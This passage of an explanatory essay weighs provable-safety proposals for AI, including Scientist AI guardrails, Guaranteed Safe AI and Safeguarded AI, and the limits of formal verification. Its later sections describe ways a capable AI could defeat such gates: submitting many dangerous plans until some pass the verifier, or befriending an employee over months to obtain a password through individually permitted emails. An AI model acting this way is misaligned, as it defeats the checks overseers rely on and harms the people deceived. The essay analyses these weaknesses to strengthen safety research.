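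The 2026 guardrail compares releasing an answer with doing nothing. It blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of harm, by more than a set limit. If the limit is 2, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, because the log-odds rise by 2.3. It allows an answer that raises the risk from 10% to 20%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.8, although this answer adds over 100 times as much risk. Designers would therefore have to consider the existing level of risk when choosing the limit.

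LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, is expanding the work. In September 2026 it secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

The proposals differ in how much people could read and check:

| Proposal | Readable or checkable parts | Learned parts |
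|---|---|---|
| Provably safe systems | Specification, proof checker, finished code and hardware rules | AI that discovers methods and writes code and proofs |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Specification, proof checker and, at the higher grades, the world model | The AI itself and, at the lower grades, the world model or the interpretation of the specification |
| Safeguarded AI, 2026 plan | Specifications, assumptions and a small proof checker | AI agents that write models, code and proofs, and some controllers |
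| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Theories in readable form, the risk limit and the surrounding code | The generator of theories and the network that estimates probabilities |

### What machines have proved so far

Machines have become much better at writing proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in the Metamath collection in 2020 and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. Ammann cites a November 2025 article in *Nature* on formal reasoning at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

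A mathematical problem comes with an exact statement of what to prove, but for software somebody has to write that statement. As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

Verified software already has a good record against attackers. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Proving it correct took what Tegmark and Omohundro call gargantuan effort. HACMS, a US defence research programme, put seL4 and other verified components into real machines, including a crewed helicopter. According to Ammann, the components held up under sustained attack by testers.

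The approach is difficult because proving software correct has required steeply more effort as the software gets larger, while AI now produces code very quickly. Ammann cites Claude Opus 4.6, which rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. ARIA is betting that AI can speed up the proofs as well.

All these results concern mathematics and software. None comes from testing a gatekeeper around a general AI system that acts in the world, and the 2026 case for Scientist AI is theoretical.

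### Models of people and cells

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. One of their examples, an AI that diagnoses diseases, would need a model of the human body. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

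They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that it proves safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a controller that makes ten decisions a second, an ε of one in 1,000 reduces this guarantee to 37% after 100 seconds. With an ε of one in a million, the guarantee is still 99.9% after the same time. The formula is sound, but somebody has to justify ε with evidence, and there is little evidence about situations that a new AI creates.

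The model can also list everything people might do, instead of predicting exactly what they will do, and the verifier can check every possibility. Suppose a pedestrian is 2 metres from a car's path and can run at 3 metres per second. She could be in the car's path in two-thirds of a second. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in that time only if it is travelling at about 12 km/h or less. The guarantee would therefore force cars to crawl past everyone on the pavement. Engineers can avoid this by assuming that pedestrians rarely jump into the road, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

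Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but people might still be unable to read or audit such a model. An AI also needs only one working plan to cause harm, whereas a verifier has to be right about every plan it approves.

### What counts as harm

Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. Developers could instead check something easier to measure, such as whether the advice contradicts medical guidelines, but a capable AI may find advice that complies with the guidelines and still hurts the patient. Ordinary mistakes in the rules become more dangerous as AIs get better at finding such gaps.

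Scientist AI would consider several interpretations of a rule, which helps when the rule's wording is ambiguous but could also make the guardrail refuse too much. For example, chemotherapy injures healthy cells, so recommending it violates at least one plausible reading of "never injure a patient".

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI could help people find flaws in that statement. This is a fair defence against rival approaches, but the problem remains for anyone who wants a guarantee, because proving the wrong property gives no protection from harms that the statement leaves out.

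### A correct proof about the wrong world

A proof shows what happens in the world model, but the real world may differ. The risk grows when an AI searches for plans that will pass the check. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of learned world models that such searches can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that 1% of dangerous plans are safe. If an AI submits 1,000 different dangerous plans, about ten will pass, each with a valid proof.

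Dalrymple and colleagues would compare the model's predictions with events while the AI is running, and switch to a trusted backup if the two diverge. They also suggest approving the AI for a limited time, after which it must pass the check again. These precautions are sensible where errors show up early and the backup can undo them, but much weaker against a single irreversible act, such as publishing instructions for a weapon.

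### Harm through permitted actions

Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. Engineers could have proved that the lock opened only with the correct code, but anyone who guessed eight zeros could still have opened it.

A capable AI might obtain a password that gives it more access by befriending an employee over several months. Every email could be polite, truthful and within the rules, so a gate that checks emails individually would probably let them all through. Current gates on agents can already miss harm that results from a series of individually harmless steps.

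The specification could cover outcomes instead of individual actions, as Guaranteed Safe AI allows. The verifier would then need to predict how the employee would respond, which requires the missing model of people. Developers could also give the AI fewer ways to affect anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a proof-writing AI only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it interact only with a proof checker. It would have little opportunity to befriend anyone, but it would no longer be a general assistant.

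### Narrow guarantees and unrestricted action

These objections are much weaker when the task is narrow. If an AI translates a program from one language to another, the specification can require the new program to give the same results as the old one. The world model then needs to cover only the program's possible inputs and what an attacker could do, so nobody has to define harm or predict human behaviour.

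Power-grid control is harder but has similar advantages. Operators can state safe limits for frequency and the load on each line, and can compare their equations with measurements every day. Ammann describes a Simplex-like design for such systems, with a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller. If a grid were too complex for engineers to write a barrier function by hand, AI could train one, and a small trusted program would check that it was valid. The guarantee would still fail if a storm brought down more lines than the model allowed for.

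Engineers could plausibly prove that a DNA synthesiser never makes any sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens. To prove that it never makes anything harmful, they would need a reliable model of how every possible sequence affects the body. The first proof would be useful now, but it wouldn't stop an AI from using the machine to make a new pathogen it had designed.

Dalrymple and colleagues' examples also include a household robot that must ensure "no harm comes to humans" and an AI that stabilises the climate without damaging ecosystems. They describe the specifications for these only in ordinary words, and nobody knows how to write adequate formal versions. Tegmark and Omohundro may be right that proof is the only way to be certain about a general AI, but that doesn't show such a proof is possible.

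Narrow guarantees could still apply to a general AI. For example, the AI might propose schedules for a power grid while a verified monitor rejected any that would overload a line. The monitor would prevent these overloads whatever the AI proposed, as long as the monitor's model of the grid was accurate and the AI had no other way to control the equipment. It would not restrict the AI's messages to the grid's employees.
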